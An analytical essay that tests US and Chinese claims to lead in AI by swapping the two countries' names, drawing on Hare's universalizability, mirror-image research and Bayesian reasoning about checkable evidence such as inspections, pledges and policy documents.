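# National claims to lead in AI, and whether they survive a symmetry test

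## What a symmetry test asks of a national claim

The American and Chinese governments each want their country to lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each treats a lead by the other as a threat. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious" copying from American AI systems, as Chan reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said it was further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", according to the state news agency Xinhua in *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

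Accusations like these usually support a stewardship claim, which is a state's claim that advanced AI is safer or more rightful in its hands than in a rival's. Because the claim is comparative, a state can support it about as well by criticizing the rival as by praising itself. Safety and rightfulness are also separate matters, since a dictatorship might run very careful laboratories while a democracy lets its companies be reckless. A government that shows its laboratories are more careful has not yet shown that it ought to be the one deciding.

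### What the claims are about

Most stewardship claims concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that counted as frontier AI two years ago probably doesn't now. The American agencies' list of US frontier models in September 2026 included Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini.

A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers send it requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters (the numbers set in training), so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it. Journalists often call these models open-source. Most American frontier models are closed, while China is pursuing wide adoption of cheaper open ones, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Both practices can be defended on safety grounds, since outsiders can examine an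 open-weight model without asking permission, but the developer can't take it back if it turns out to be dangerous.

Export controls are legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad. In AI they mainly cover the advanced chips that companies use to train and run models, and US-led controls keep the most advanced of these out of China.

Legitimacy has two senses. A government is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule or decide, and in the sociological sense if people accept that it has that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* calls the sociological sense descriptive and traces an influential version of it to the sociologist Max Weber. A good opinion survey could do much to settle whether a government is legitimate in the sociological sense. It couldn't settle the normative question, because people may accept a government that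 has no right to rule them, for instance when it controls what they read.

States compete for sociological legitimacy abroad as well as at home. In *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, the policy researcher Davutoğlu compared the AI policy documents that the American and Chinese governments released in July 2025. The American document emphasized dominance and private enterprise, while the Chinese one emphasized cooperation and a role for the United Nations. Davutoğlu found the same aims behind both: control, legitimacy and influence. This is an interpretation, since motives are hard to establish from policy papers. But it shows why comparing vocabulary isn't enough, because two governments can make the same kind of claim in different words, or use the same words with very different support.

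### The test in four steps

The symmetry test is a way of looking past the wording. It consists of swapping the names in a claim and asking whether the claim is then as well supported as before. In practice it goes like this:

1. State the claim together with the premise that is supposed to support it.
2. Swap the names of the two states.
3. Ask whether the premise still holds.
4. If it doesn't, ask who could check the difference.

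The first step takes much of the effort. Nobody can test "Country A is the safest steward of AI" without a reason for it, such as that the country's companies give outside experts their models to test before release. Readers can then check whether Country B's companies do the same. Official claims often combine several premises, and the countries have to be swapped in each one separately because the results may differ.

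Suppose A's premise is that its values put people first. Officials in B say the same of B's values, and both sides cite speeches, strategy papers and declarations of principle. The premise is a mirror claim, meaning that rivals each make it about themselves with the same kind of support.

Now suppose that A's law requires companies to submit their most capable models to an outside testing body, which publishes its results, and that B has no such law. The premise becomes false when the names are swapped, so the claim is asymmetric, meaning that the evidence supports it for one state and not for its rival. It is also checkable, because someone loyal to neither side could confirm or refute it from available evidence. A lawyer in Brazil, for example, could read both states' statutes and look up the published results. Even if the premise is confirmed, the conclusion may not follow. Whether the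 tests catch anything dangerous is a further claim that has to be checked separately.

A symmetry test gives an awkward result when a claim is asymmetric but outsiders cannot check it. Suppose A says that its intelligence services use AI only under strict internal rules and that B's services have no such rules. This could be true, and an official in A with the right clearance might know that it is. But outsiders have only A's word for both parts, so they cannot tell the claim from a mirror claim and should give it the same weight until there is evidence they can check. Governments can often provide that evidence by declassifying the rules or letting an inspector read them.

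### Why the names must drop out

Philosophers tested claims by swapping names long before anyone argued about AI. The British moral philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) held that moral judgments are universalizable, meaning that someone who makes a moral judgment about one case is committed to the same judgment about any case with the same relevant features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that a change in who is involved doesn't by itself count as a relevant feature.

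Hare's example, from *Freedom and Reason* (1963), is a creditor who can legally have his debtor imprisoned but who also owes money to a third person. If he says only "I will put him in prison", we may have no argument against him. If he says "I ought to put him in prison", he commits himself to a principle about what creditors should do to debtors, and that principle would send him to prison too, which he is unlikely to want. Hare thought the argument worked even against a creditor who owed nothing, since the principle would still apply to him if he ever fell into debt.

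A stewardship claim works like a claim about what "I ought" to do. A government that says "we should lead" and gives a reason relies on a principle about which states should lead, and that principle also applies to its rival.

A universal principle can still be very narrow. Hare distinguished universal rules, which refer to no individual, from general ones, which cover a wide class of cases. "Always give true evidence on oath" is universal but quite specific. So is "the state whose courts can stop its government from misusing AI should lead", which names no state but might fit only one. A claim based on it would be asymmetric but respectable. "We should lead because we are who we are" fails the test because it depends on who is making the claim.

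This leaves room for cheating, because a speaker can usually find some general feature that happens to fit only their own side, such as having trained the first model of a certain size. Hare's remedy was to ask whether the speaker would accept the rule if they were on the other side of it. If officials would abandon a rule once their rival satisfied it, the rule was not their real reason for claiming the lead. Hare at first made an exception for the "fanatic", who is so devoted to an ideal that he accepts its harsh results for himself, though he later tried to remove the exception. The nearest equivalent here is a government that says the strongest state should lead, whichever state that is. That position would be consistent but would no longer include any claim about safety.

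### Why matching statements are weak evidence

Hare's argument concerns what speakers are committed to. Psychologists have studied how often rivals do in fact describe themselves and each other in the same terms. The best-known early study is a 1961 report by the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner on how Americans and Russians saw each other. According to Fisher (2008), in *Contributions of Social Psychology to The Analysis and Resolution of International Conflict*, it found that the Americans' distorted view of Russia was surprisingly similar to the Russians' view of America, and that each saw the other as an untrustworthy aggressor. Researchers have since found similar mirror images in many other conflicts. Yılmaz (2005), in *Enemy Images and Conflict*, cites a joint poll from 1989 in which 81 percent of Greeks were suspicious of Turks and 80 percent of Turks were suspicious of Greeks.

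There are several explanations, and they probably overlap. Fisher describes a self-serving bias that leads people to judge the same behaviour more kindly when their own group does it. Yılmaz says politicians sometimes cultivate an enemy on purpose, to justify military spending or to draw attention away from trouble at home. *Perceived rivalry in intergroup conflict* describes image theory, which holds that people's picture of another nation helps guide or justify the policies they prefer towards it. On any of these accounts, a government has reasons to call itself the better steward whether or not it is one.

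When two countries make the same accusation against each other, one of them may still be right, and they need not be equally bad. Yılmaz points out that enemy images sometimes rest on real experience, and gives Nazi Germany as a case where the enemy really was aggressive. In the late 1930s a German and a British official could each have called the other's country a menace to peace, in nearly identical sentences, and only the British official would have been right. Since both could make the accusation, it takes other evidence to tell which speaker is right.

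Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. It works with odds:

*odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)*

Suppose an outsider thinks a given state is as likely as not to be the safer steward. Suppose also that a safer state would call itself the safest 95 percent of the time, and a less safe one would do so 90 percent of the time. If the state calls itself the safest, the odds that it is the safer steward become 95 to 90, or a probability of 51 percent, so the outsider has learned almost nothing. Even if safer states always made this claim, the probability would reach only 53 percent.

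Now suppose that the safer state would let in foreign inspectors 40 percent of the time, and the less safe one 5 percent of the time. If the state lets them in, the odds become 40 to 5, or 8 to 1, and the probability rises to 89 percent. All these rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. They give four possible outcomes:

| What the outsider sees | Chance if the state is safer | Chance if it is less safe | Belief that it is safer, starting from 50% |
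|---|---|---|---|
| It calls itself the safest | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| It does not call itself the safest | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| It admits foreign inspectors | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| It refuses foreign inspectors | 60% | 95% | 39% |

A refusal counts only moderately against a state, because in this example most safer states refuse too. They may have military secrets to protect, or they may dislike being inspected.

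When both rivals claim to be the safest, even the small effect of a single claim disappears. Suppose that exactly one of the two is the safer steward and that each acts independently. The chance that both call themselves the safest is 0.95 × 0.90 whichever is safer, so the two claims cancel and the outsider is back at 50 percent. But if one admits inspectors and the other refuses, the combined odds are (0.40 × 0.95) to (0.05 × 0.60), or nearly 13 to 1, that the state admitting inspectors is the safer one.

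Real observers seldom start at 50 percent. Someone sympathetic to the state might start at 80 percent and someone hostile to it at 20. The boast moves them to about 81 and 21 percent, as far apart as before. The admission of inspectors moves them to about 97 and 67 percent, so the hostile observer now also thinks the state is probably the safer one. It matters whether a claim is checkable mainly because good evidence can move people who disagreed at the start, provided they roughly agree on how likely each kind of state was to produce it.

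That proviso often fails between rivals. According to Yılmaz, the American government during the Cold War took contentious Soviet behavior as confirmation of an aggressive nature, and attributed conciliatory behavior to military weakness or some other circumstance. Bayes' rule doesn't permit this. If admitting inspectors raises the probability that a state is the safer one, refusing them has to lower it, as it does in the table. Someone who would take a rival's refusal as evidence of guilt has to take its agreement as some evidence of innocence.

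The inspection figures also depend on inspections being hard to fake. Suppose less safe states learned to stage them with tidy sites and rehearsed staff, and so admitted inspectors 30 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The same invitation would then raise the outsider's confidence from 50 percent to only 57 percent.

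## The American case for leadership

American officials of both parties have argued that the United States should lead the world in AI. The Biden administration presented American leadership as a way to keep AI safe and defend democracy. The second Trump administration has presented AI as a contest and argued that winning it would bring freedom and prosperity. Both are stewardship claims, but they rest on partly different premises, so a symmetry test has to examine each premise separately.

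### Leadership for safety and democratic values

President Joe Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, issued on October 24, 2024, is the fullest official statement of the first position. Trump has since reversed much of the policy around it. The memorandum sets out, partly in a classified annex, how military, intelligence and civilian agencies should develop and use AI for national security. The public text begins with the reasons for wanting an American lead.

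Biden warned that misused AI could strengthen authoritarian governments, help them abuse human rights and weaken democratic institutions elsewhere. AI could also do unintended harm if developers and agencies didn't build in enough protection. He then argued that losing the technological edge to unnamed "strategic competitors" would harm American security and "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide". He concluded that the United States had to lead in developing "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI".

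Biden gave two reasons why an American lead would make AI safer. First, he wrote, the United States had led in many earlier technologies, both in capabilities and in the tests, standards and norms that let other countries adopt them with confidence. Second, a technological lead would let "like-minded" countries and organizations work together to reduce accidents and misuse, and to slow the spread of digital authoritarianism. His case for the United States in particular thus depended on its history of setting standards, its allies and its democratic values.

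Biden also accepted that leadership carried some obligations. He required government uses of AI to respect civil liberties and privacy, and he judged American success partly by whether the country helped build international norms and institutions. He asked the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to arrange voluntary testing of frontier models.

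A less familiar premise is that the United States leads partly because talented foreigners choose to live there. Biden wrote that the American AI industry depended heavily on scientists and engineers who had immigrated, and he made it a national security priority to bring in more of them. Outsiders can check this claim about the country's attractiveness against migration figures.

### From leadership to dominance

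Trump set out the second position on January 23, 2025, three days after returning to office, in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump credited the existing lead to free markets, research institutions and "entrepreneurial spirit", and said that keeping it would require AI systems free from ideological bias.

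The order is barely two pages long. Trump named no rival in it and did not mention allies or democracy. The word "safe" appears only in the title of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump had already revoked. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy.

Vice President JD Vance supplied the missing argument less than three weeks later, at an international summit in Paris. According to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power stations and chip factories. He warned that heavy regulation would kill the industry early and favour the large companies already in it, which were often the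 ones asking for safety rules. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, which supports this approach, calls it "permissionless innovation", meaning that developers may try things without first asking the government.

Vance relied most on free speech to set the United States apart. He promised that American AI would never become "a tool for authoritarian censorship", and accused hostile foreign governments of using AI to rewrite history and censor speech. Any country that partnered with such regimes, he said, would be chaining itself to "an authoritarian master". But he made the same complaint about the European Union, whose Digital Services Act he criticized for policing "so-called misinformation", and about American image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. His free-speech premise therefore counted against some American allies and,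 at times, American companies, as well as China.

Vance's remarks on workers also differed from Biden's case. He linked AI to the administration's "worker first approach to immigration" and predicted that Americans trained to use AI would bring back jobs that companies had moved abroad. He did not credit foreign talent for the country's lead.

### The Action Plan's race argument

The fullest statement of the case for American dominance is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July with an introduction signed by three of Trump's senior advisers, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio. They described AI as a race for "global dominance" and compared it to the space race. They argued that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and reap most of the economic and military benefits. When the White House (2025) announced the plan, Rubio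 called winning the race "non-negotiable".

This is an early official form of the race argument, the argument that a state must lead in AI because otherwise a worse rival will. The first half of it, about the size of the prize, applies to any large country. The plan's authors then added several premises about why the winner should be the United States:

- **Free speech.** They wanted AI that pursues "objective truth", and proposed that federal agencies buy models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". They also asked CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions.
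- **Markets.** Private companies were to lead, with the government removing "red tape" and supporting open-weight models "founded on American values".
- **Alliances.** The United States would export its chips, models and standards to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". Its officials would also counter Chinese influence in bodies such as the United Nations.
- **Technical lead.** The plan's authors said that America led in data centers, computing hardware and models, and wanted to turn that into a lasting alliance.

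The plan set stricter terms for allies than they had faced under Biden. It called for partners to adopt American export controls and proposed secondary tariffs on those that stepped in to supply the controlled goods themselves.

The plan still addressed safety. It conceded that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and recommended research on making models easier to understand and control. It also gave a safety reason for staying ahead. Because American models were the most capable, their dangers were probably a preview of what adversaries would soon have, so American testers could find those dangers first. This argument requires only that the United States is ahead and runs tests, so even someone who doubts that American companies are unusually careful could accept it.

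The administration admitted that China was doing better on electricity, which data centers use in large amounts. In its web summary of *America's AI Action Plan*, it conceded that the United States has barely expanded its energy capacity since the 1970s, while China has enlarged its grid quickly. On this input, the claim to lead depended on the government fixing a weakness.

### What officials added in 2026

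At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the case for American AI to governments deciding whose AI to buy. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he called America the "only AI superpower willing and able to truly empower partner nations" in pursuing AI sovereignty, by which he meant a country's ability to own and run the AI it relies on. He said American firms could build the infrastructure and hand it over ("They build it; it's yours"), and buyers could adapt American models to their own languages "without embedded political orthodoxies".

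Kratsios argued that the United States would respect its buyers' independence and that no other AI superpower would offer the same. He backed this promise with measures including development finance and the Tech Prosperity Corps, a volunteer program to send technical helpers to importing countries. To support the wider claim that the United States leads in AI, he said that more than three quarters of the billion people using the leading American AI platforms were outside the country, and that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year. Those figures are evidence of popularity and planned investment, but the promise about independence needed further evidence, because a product can be popular and still leave its buyers dependent.

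Kratsios also argued that too much talk about risk produced bureaucracy and centralization, and so increased the danger of "tyrannical control". "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said. Biden had wanted the United States to be judged partly by its work in international institutions, so this changed what leadership was supposed to involve. But according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the United States endorsed the summit's Delhi Declaration, which suggests that it may still support voluntary, nonbinding cooperation.

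In June, Trump signed a memorandum that told the security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoked certain Biden-era restrictions, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* explains.

Trump's own remarks that summer were much simpler than the documents. The news agency IANS reported in *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026) that he told CNBC "whoever's number one" would win the race, and that the country needed some guardrails but should "do as little as possible". In August, according to IANS's *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026), he said he wanted regulation under which companies could "continue to lead". In both reports, he said the United States was already well ahead of China.

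By September Trump was under pressure to say more about safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had just called for the AI industry to slow down, and reporters asked Trump whether it should. He replied that he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He also said winning would help with the risks. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, agreed that AI needed some guardrails, but said losing the edge to China would threaten national security. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted action to slow the pace.

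Nothing in "Whoever wins AI wins" sets the United States apart, so a Chinese leader could say it with equal support. It explains why a government might want to be first, but not why anyone else should want that government to be first. That argument has to come from the other texts. Trump tried to offer one when he said that winning would reduce the risks, but he did not explain how.

### How the companies put the case

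AI companies were making a more developed version of the argument before Trump returned to office. They usually framed it around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that both Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, say a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones do. They also quote the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay reportedly had influence in Washington, as writing that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

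Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they identify four assumptions its supporters have to make. The first is that AGI is feasible soon. The second is that controlling it while competitors don't would give a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The third is that it matters a great deal who gets that advantage, and the fourth is that some rival is trying to get it or is likely to try. Anyone who accepts all four has a reason of national self-interest to race, and any country could give the same reason.

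The moral version, that the world should want the United States to win, also requires believing that an American win would be much better for the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the usual reason: liberal democracies would be substantially less likely to use a decisive advantage for bad ends. They might leave other countries alone, or they might spread liberal democracy. Only this version is a stewardship claim, and switching between the two versions causes a good deal of confusion.

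Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reached a different policy from similar premises. In a July 2024 open letter, he defended releasing open-weight models, arguing that America's advantage lay in decentralized, open innovation. He thought closing the models wouldn't keep them from China and would mostly handicap the United States and its allies. Altman's and Amodei's companies keep their best models closed, so believing that the democratic side should lead doesn't settle how its companies should behave.

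The companies also have money at stake, and the argument has been useful to them in domestic disputes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI opposed regulating the use of copyrighted material, arguing that regulation would damage American prospects against China. The argument may still be sound, but companies would have reason to make it whether or not it was true, so their making it is weak evidence for it.

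### How senators took it up

The best evidence on how the case for American leadership spread from companies to lawmakers comes from Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. Leach studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight. A Judiciary subcommittee held them in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate, and heard 15 hours of testimony.

Leach used thematic analysis, which involves labeling passages of text by what they express and grouping the labels into themes. Leach first classified the witnesses by the interest they represented, such as industry, academia or government. Leach then coded the text by statement, mostly in passages of about three lines, while writing memos on the shared understandings of AI that came up. The analysis found three themes. Participants described AI as enormously beneficial and as inevitable, and they expressed what Leach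 calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's values and interests.

Several witnesses contrasted the United States with China when arguing about domestic regulation. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia, warned senators against a "Chinese model approach" to regulation and praised the market-driven American tradition. William Dally, chief scientist at the chip company NVIDIA, asked them to balance security concerns against preserving the American lead. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that China was making its AI "reinforce the core values of the Chinese Communist Party" and wanted to promote AI that would strengthen open markets, open societies and democracy. Senator Amy Klobuchar, also a Democrat, spoke of an "American way of putting things in place". Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's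 chair, called AI "a form of expression", introducing the free-speech premise well before Vance's speech.

These quotations are good evidence that Democrats as well as Republicans held the view that American AI carries American values. They are weaker evidence for Leach's argument that the view came from industry. Coons voiced his concern in the first of the six hearings, so he may have already held it. Leach also gives representative examples rather than counts, so it's hard to tell how common the theme was. The share of industry witnesses is uncertain too, because the paper puts the number of witnesses at 21 in one place and describes industry as "ten of sixteen" participants in another. Industry therefore supplied somewhere between about half and just over 60 percent of the witnesses.

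In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to acquire AGI modeled on the Manhattan Project, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note.

### The argument from checks on power

The argument behind the slogans depends on institutions, not on Americans being kinder or wiser than anyone else. Its premise is that advanced AI will concentrate a great deal of power in some government's hands. Any government might abuse that power, even a well-meaning one, because its leaders will change and nobody can vet their successors. It therefore matters a lot whether anyone can stop an abuse once it has begun. Where there is a free press, independent courts and competitive elections, reporters can discover the abuse, judges can order it to stop and voters can remove the people responsible. Without these, hardly anyone outside the government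 can make it change course. It is therefore safer for the power to go to a government that the press, courts and voters can check.

A small calculation shows how much the ability to correct abuses can matter. Suppose two governments are equally prone to abuse: in any year of good behavior, each has a 10 percent chance of starting to misuse AI seriously. In country A, the press, courts and voters have a 50 percent chance each year of ending the misuse. In country B the yearly chance is 2 percent. Over the long run, each country spends this share of its time under misuse:

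*share = chance of starting ÷ (chance of starting + chance of ending)*

For A that is 10 ÷ 60, or about 17 percent, and for B it is 10 ÷ 12, or about 83 percent. A typical episode lasts two years in A and fifty in B. The numbers are invented, but they show that two equally fallible governments can have very different records if only one of them can be corrected.

Supporters can add that AI raises the stakes, because a government with cheap automated surveillance and censorship might reduce its chance of being corrected almost to zero. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify lasting authoritarian domination as the most common fear behind calls to race. But the same tools could weaken country A's institutions, so the argument must assume both that American checks work on AI today and that they will keep working as AI gives the government more power.

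The argument from democratic checks doesn't by itself show that the United States in particular should lead, since it supports Japan or France over China just as well. American officials add that the United States is the democracy with the technical lead. The checks also belong mostly to Americans. Kenyan voters can't remove an American president, so anyone who offers this argument to Kenyans is assuming that institutions built to protect Americans will also restrain what the American government does abroad.

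### The claims to be tested

Taken apart in this way, the American case contains seven claims:

1. The United States is likelier than China to develop frontier AI safely, because it has a record of leading on tests and standards as well as on capabilities.
2. American AI leaves people free to speak and to find out facts, while Chinese AI carries the censorship of the Chinese Communist Party.
3. Open markets and private companies produce better AI, and spread control over it more widely, than state direction does.
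4. Countries that build on American AI keep control of their own systems, while countries that build on Chinese AI become dependent on China.
5. Power over AI is safer in American hands because courts, voters and the press can check the American government and cannot check the Chinese one.
6. The United States is ahead in AI, so it is best placed to discover the dangers first and to set standards for everyone else.
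7. If the United States doesn't lead, China will, and the world will be worse off.

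## The Chinese case for leadership

In speeches and papers meant for other countries, Chinese officials say that no country should dominate AI, and they present China as the power that shares its technology and works through bodies every state can join. They almost never say that China should lead the world in AI. Their position is still a stewardship claim, since it implies that AI will be in better hands if China helps write the rules than if the United States gets its way. But officials leave the comparison implicit, condemning "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" without naming the country they have in mind.

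### Three texts for foreign readers

Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, announced the first of the main texts on October 18, 2023, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). He was speaking at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's program for building infrastructure abroad. The full text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), lists principles addressed to all governments. China's ambassador to the United Nations sent it to the secretary-general a few days later, with the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

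The second text is the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 26, three days after the White House released its own action plan, and covers 13 subjects, from data centers to technical standards.

Xi made the case in person at the next year's conference, on July 17, 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and called China a "responsible major country" that supplies the world with public goods.

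### The premises that set China apart

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less of it for others and the provider can't easily keep anyone out, as with street lighting. In the 2025 plan, officials described AI itself as an "international public good that benefits humanity". In 2026 Xi said more narrowly that China was committed to providing public goods relating to AI. That claim is easier to defend, because only part of AI fits the economists' definition. Any number of people can copy a published model without using it up. Chips, electricity and places on a training course are scarce, so a country that gives them away has less left for itself. Sharing those is a form of aid, and the value of a promise to do so depends on the amount.

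Published models are therefore central to the Chinese case. Officials usually say "open source", which for large AI models mostly means open-weight release. In 2023 they called for AI technologies to be available to the public on open-source terms. In 2025 they added proposals for cross-border developer communities and shared technical documentation, but asked only for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". The hosts of the 2026 conference encouraged open-source development while respecting "the independent choices of enterprises", according to their closing statement in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). A Chinese company could keep its best model closed, and the government could declare a model sensitive, without breaking any commitment in these texts.

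A third premise is that China helps the Global South, an informal name for the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Wang and Jiang, researchers at a Fudan University center on AI governance, write that a few countries and leading companies hold most of the advantages in computing power, data, models and standard setting, while many developing countries lack infrastructure and face high costs. Xi warned of a "new historical injustice" if this continued. In the 2023 initiative, officials said all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. They also said suppliers should obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and they opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's affairs. In New Delhi, Kratsios offered buyers of American AI much the same respect for their independence.

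The fourth premise is that countries should make the rules through the United Nations. In 2023, officials proposed that governments discuss setting up an international AI institution within the UN framework. In the 2025 plan they wrote of taking the UN "as the main channel", though in a passage about wider digital cooperation. In the same plan they backed two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments.

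The wording has since varied. In 2026 Xi spoke of the UN's "important role", while the conference hosts spoke of its "central role". China still supports the UN, but in the same week it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is headquartered in Shanghai and, Caixin (2026) reports, operates outside the UN system. The hosts described WAICO as open to all countries and faithful to the UN Charter.

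Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford University, sees a different motive in China's preference for UN bodies. In *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, Mok (2025) writes that China has tried for decades to move decisions about the internet from mixed bodies that include engineers, companies and civil society groups to bodies that governments control. He expects the same for AI. Chinese officials did endorse "multi-stakeholder" governance in the 2025 plan, where they welcomed companies and think tanks into the discussion. But governments could still make all the decisions, so Mok could still be right.

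One of officials' two premises on safety is that China gives development and security equal weight, a phrase that appears in the 2023 initiative. Xi (2026) repeated it in Shanghai, saying in the Chinese original of *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* that China always treats development and security as equally important. The official English version has him laying "great emphasis on safety and security", which drops the comparison with development and so sounds like a stronger safety commitment. The Chinese word *anquan* also covers both safety and security, so it can refer to preventing accidents, stopping criminals or protecting the state. A government could spend heavily on protecting the state and truthfully say that it took *anquan* seriously.

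The other safety premise is that AI must always remain under human control. Officials said this in nearly the same words in 2023 and 2026, and Xi ended his Shanghai speech by saying that measures against loss of control had to keep up as the technology advanced. The conference hosts also asked the leading AI companies to fit their language models with "necessary guardrails" and to deploy frontier models safely. These are statements of intent, and evidence that they are being carried out has to come from Chinese regulation and company practice.

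Finally, Xi asked governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. This is almost certainly aimed at American export controls, and it matches the 2023 initiative's objection to disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies". But Xi didn't say what counts as overstretching, so American officials could accept the principle and reply that advanced chips are a proper security concern.

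### What Xi pledged in Shanghai

Xi also made three checkable pledges to developing countries. All run for five years, so they fall due in July 2031.

| Pledge | What would show delivery | What the pledge leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programs | Enrollment figures by country and year | Whether a one-week seminar counts the same as a long course, and whether unfilled places count |
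| AI application centers with six groupings: the African Union, the Arab League, ASEAN (Southeast Asia), CELAC (Latin America and the Caribbean), BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization | Six centers with staff, budgets and working projects | How large a center must be, and who controls it |
| Use of the AI weather-warning system MAZU in 30 countries | Weather services in 30 countries issuing warnings with it | Whether countries that already use it count, and whether a trial is enough |

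The training pledge amounts to 1,000 places a year, which is seven or eight for each of the roughly 130 developing countries if split evenly. That could matter to a small weather service or a ministry with no AI staff, but it won't do much to close the gap that Wang and Jiang describe.

None of the three pledges covers computing power or the release of models, the things a country most needs to build its own AI. Government departments issued a separate plan for international cooperation on the same day. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists access to computing power and open-source development among the plan's eight areas. But the article gives no quantities or deadlines, so an outsider would find it hard to say in 2031 whether China had carried out the plan.

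### The plans at home

Officials write quite differently for Chinese readers. The State Council, China's cabinet, published its main AI strategy in July 2017, and a group of specialists translated it as DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017). It contains three targets:

- By 2020, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI.
- By 2025, some of its AI technologies and applications were to be the best in the world.
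- By 2030, it was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center".

The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to gain a first-mover advantage and occupy the "commanding heights" of the technology. It linked AI to national defense and asked for research to flow both ways between civilian and military users. It also expected AI to help maintain social stability by detecting changes in what groups were thinking and feeling. The texts for foreigners contain no equivalent of these statements.

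On reported figures, China has already met one of the State Council's 2030 targets, a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. In *习近平总书记指引人工智能发展与治理*, Zhang, Sun and Gong (2026), three reporters for the state news agency, put the industry's value above 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, though officials may not count the same industries as they did in 2017. The technical target looks further off. In *Balancing capability and responsibility* (2026), a commentary in the state magazine Beijing Review, Huang and Wang conceded that American companies make most of the top ten models and estimated that China lags by about six months.

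Xi himself uses competitive language with the Party leadership. In April 2025 he told a study session of the Politburo, the roughly two dozen people who run the Party, that China had to make research breakthroughs to "win superiority in the field of AI", according to the state media summary in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He also wanted China to master advanced chips and build hardware and software that it controlled itself.

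China's legislature adopted the current national blueprint, the 15th Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, in EUCLERA's English translation, sets the goals of "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields" and a "dominant position" in the development of technology. It mentions "fierce international competition" and says that hegemony and power politics pose greater threats than before. On AI, it calls for better chips and algorithms, research on interpretability (understanding how models reach their outputs) and exploration of "pathways towards general AI". It gives much more space to the "AI+" initiative, a drive to use AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government.

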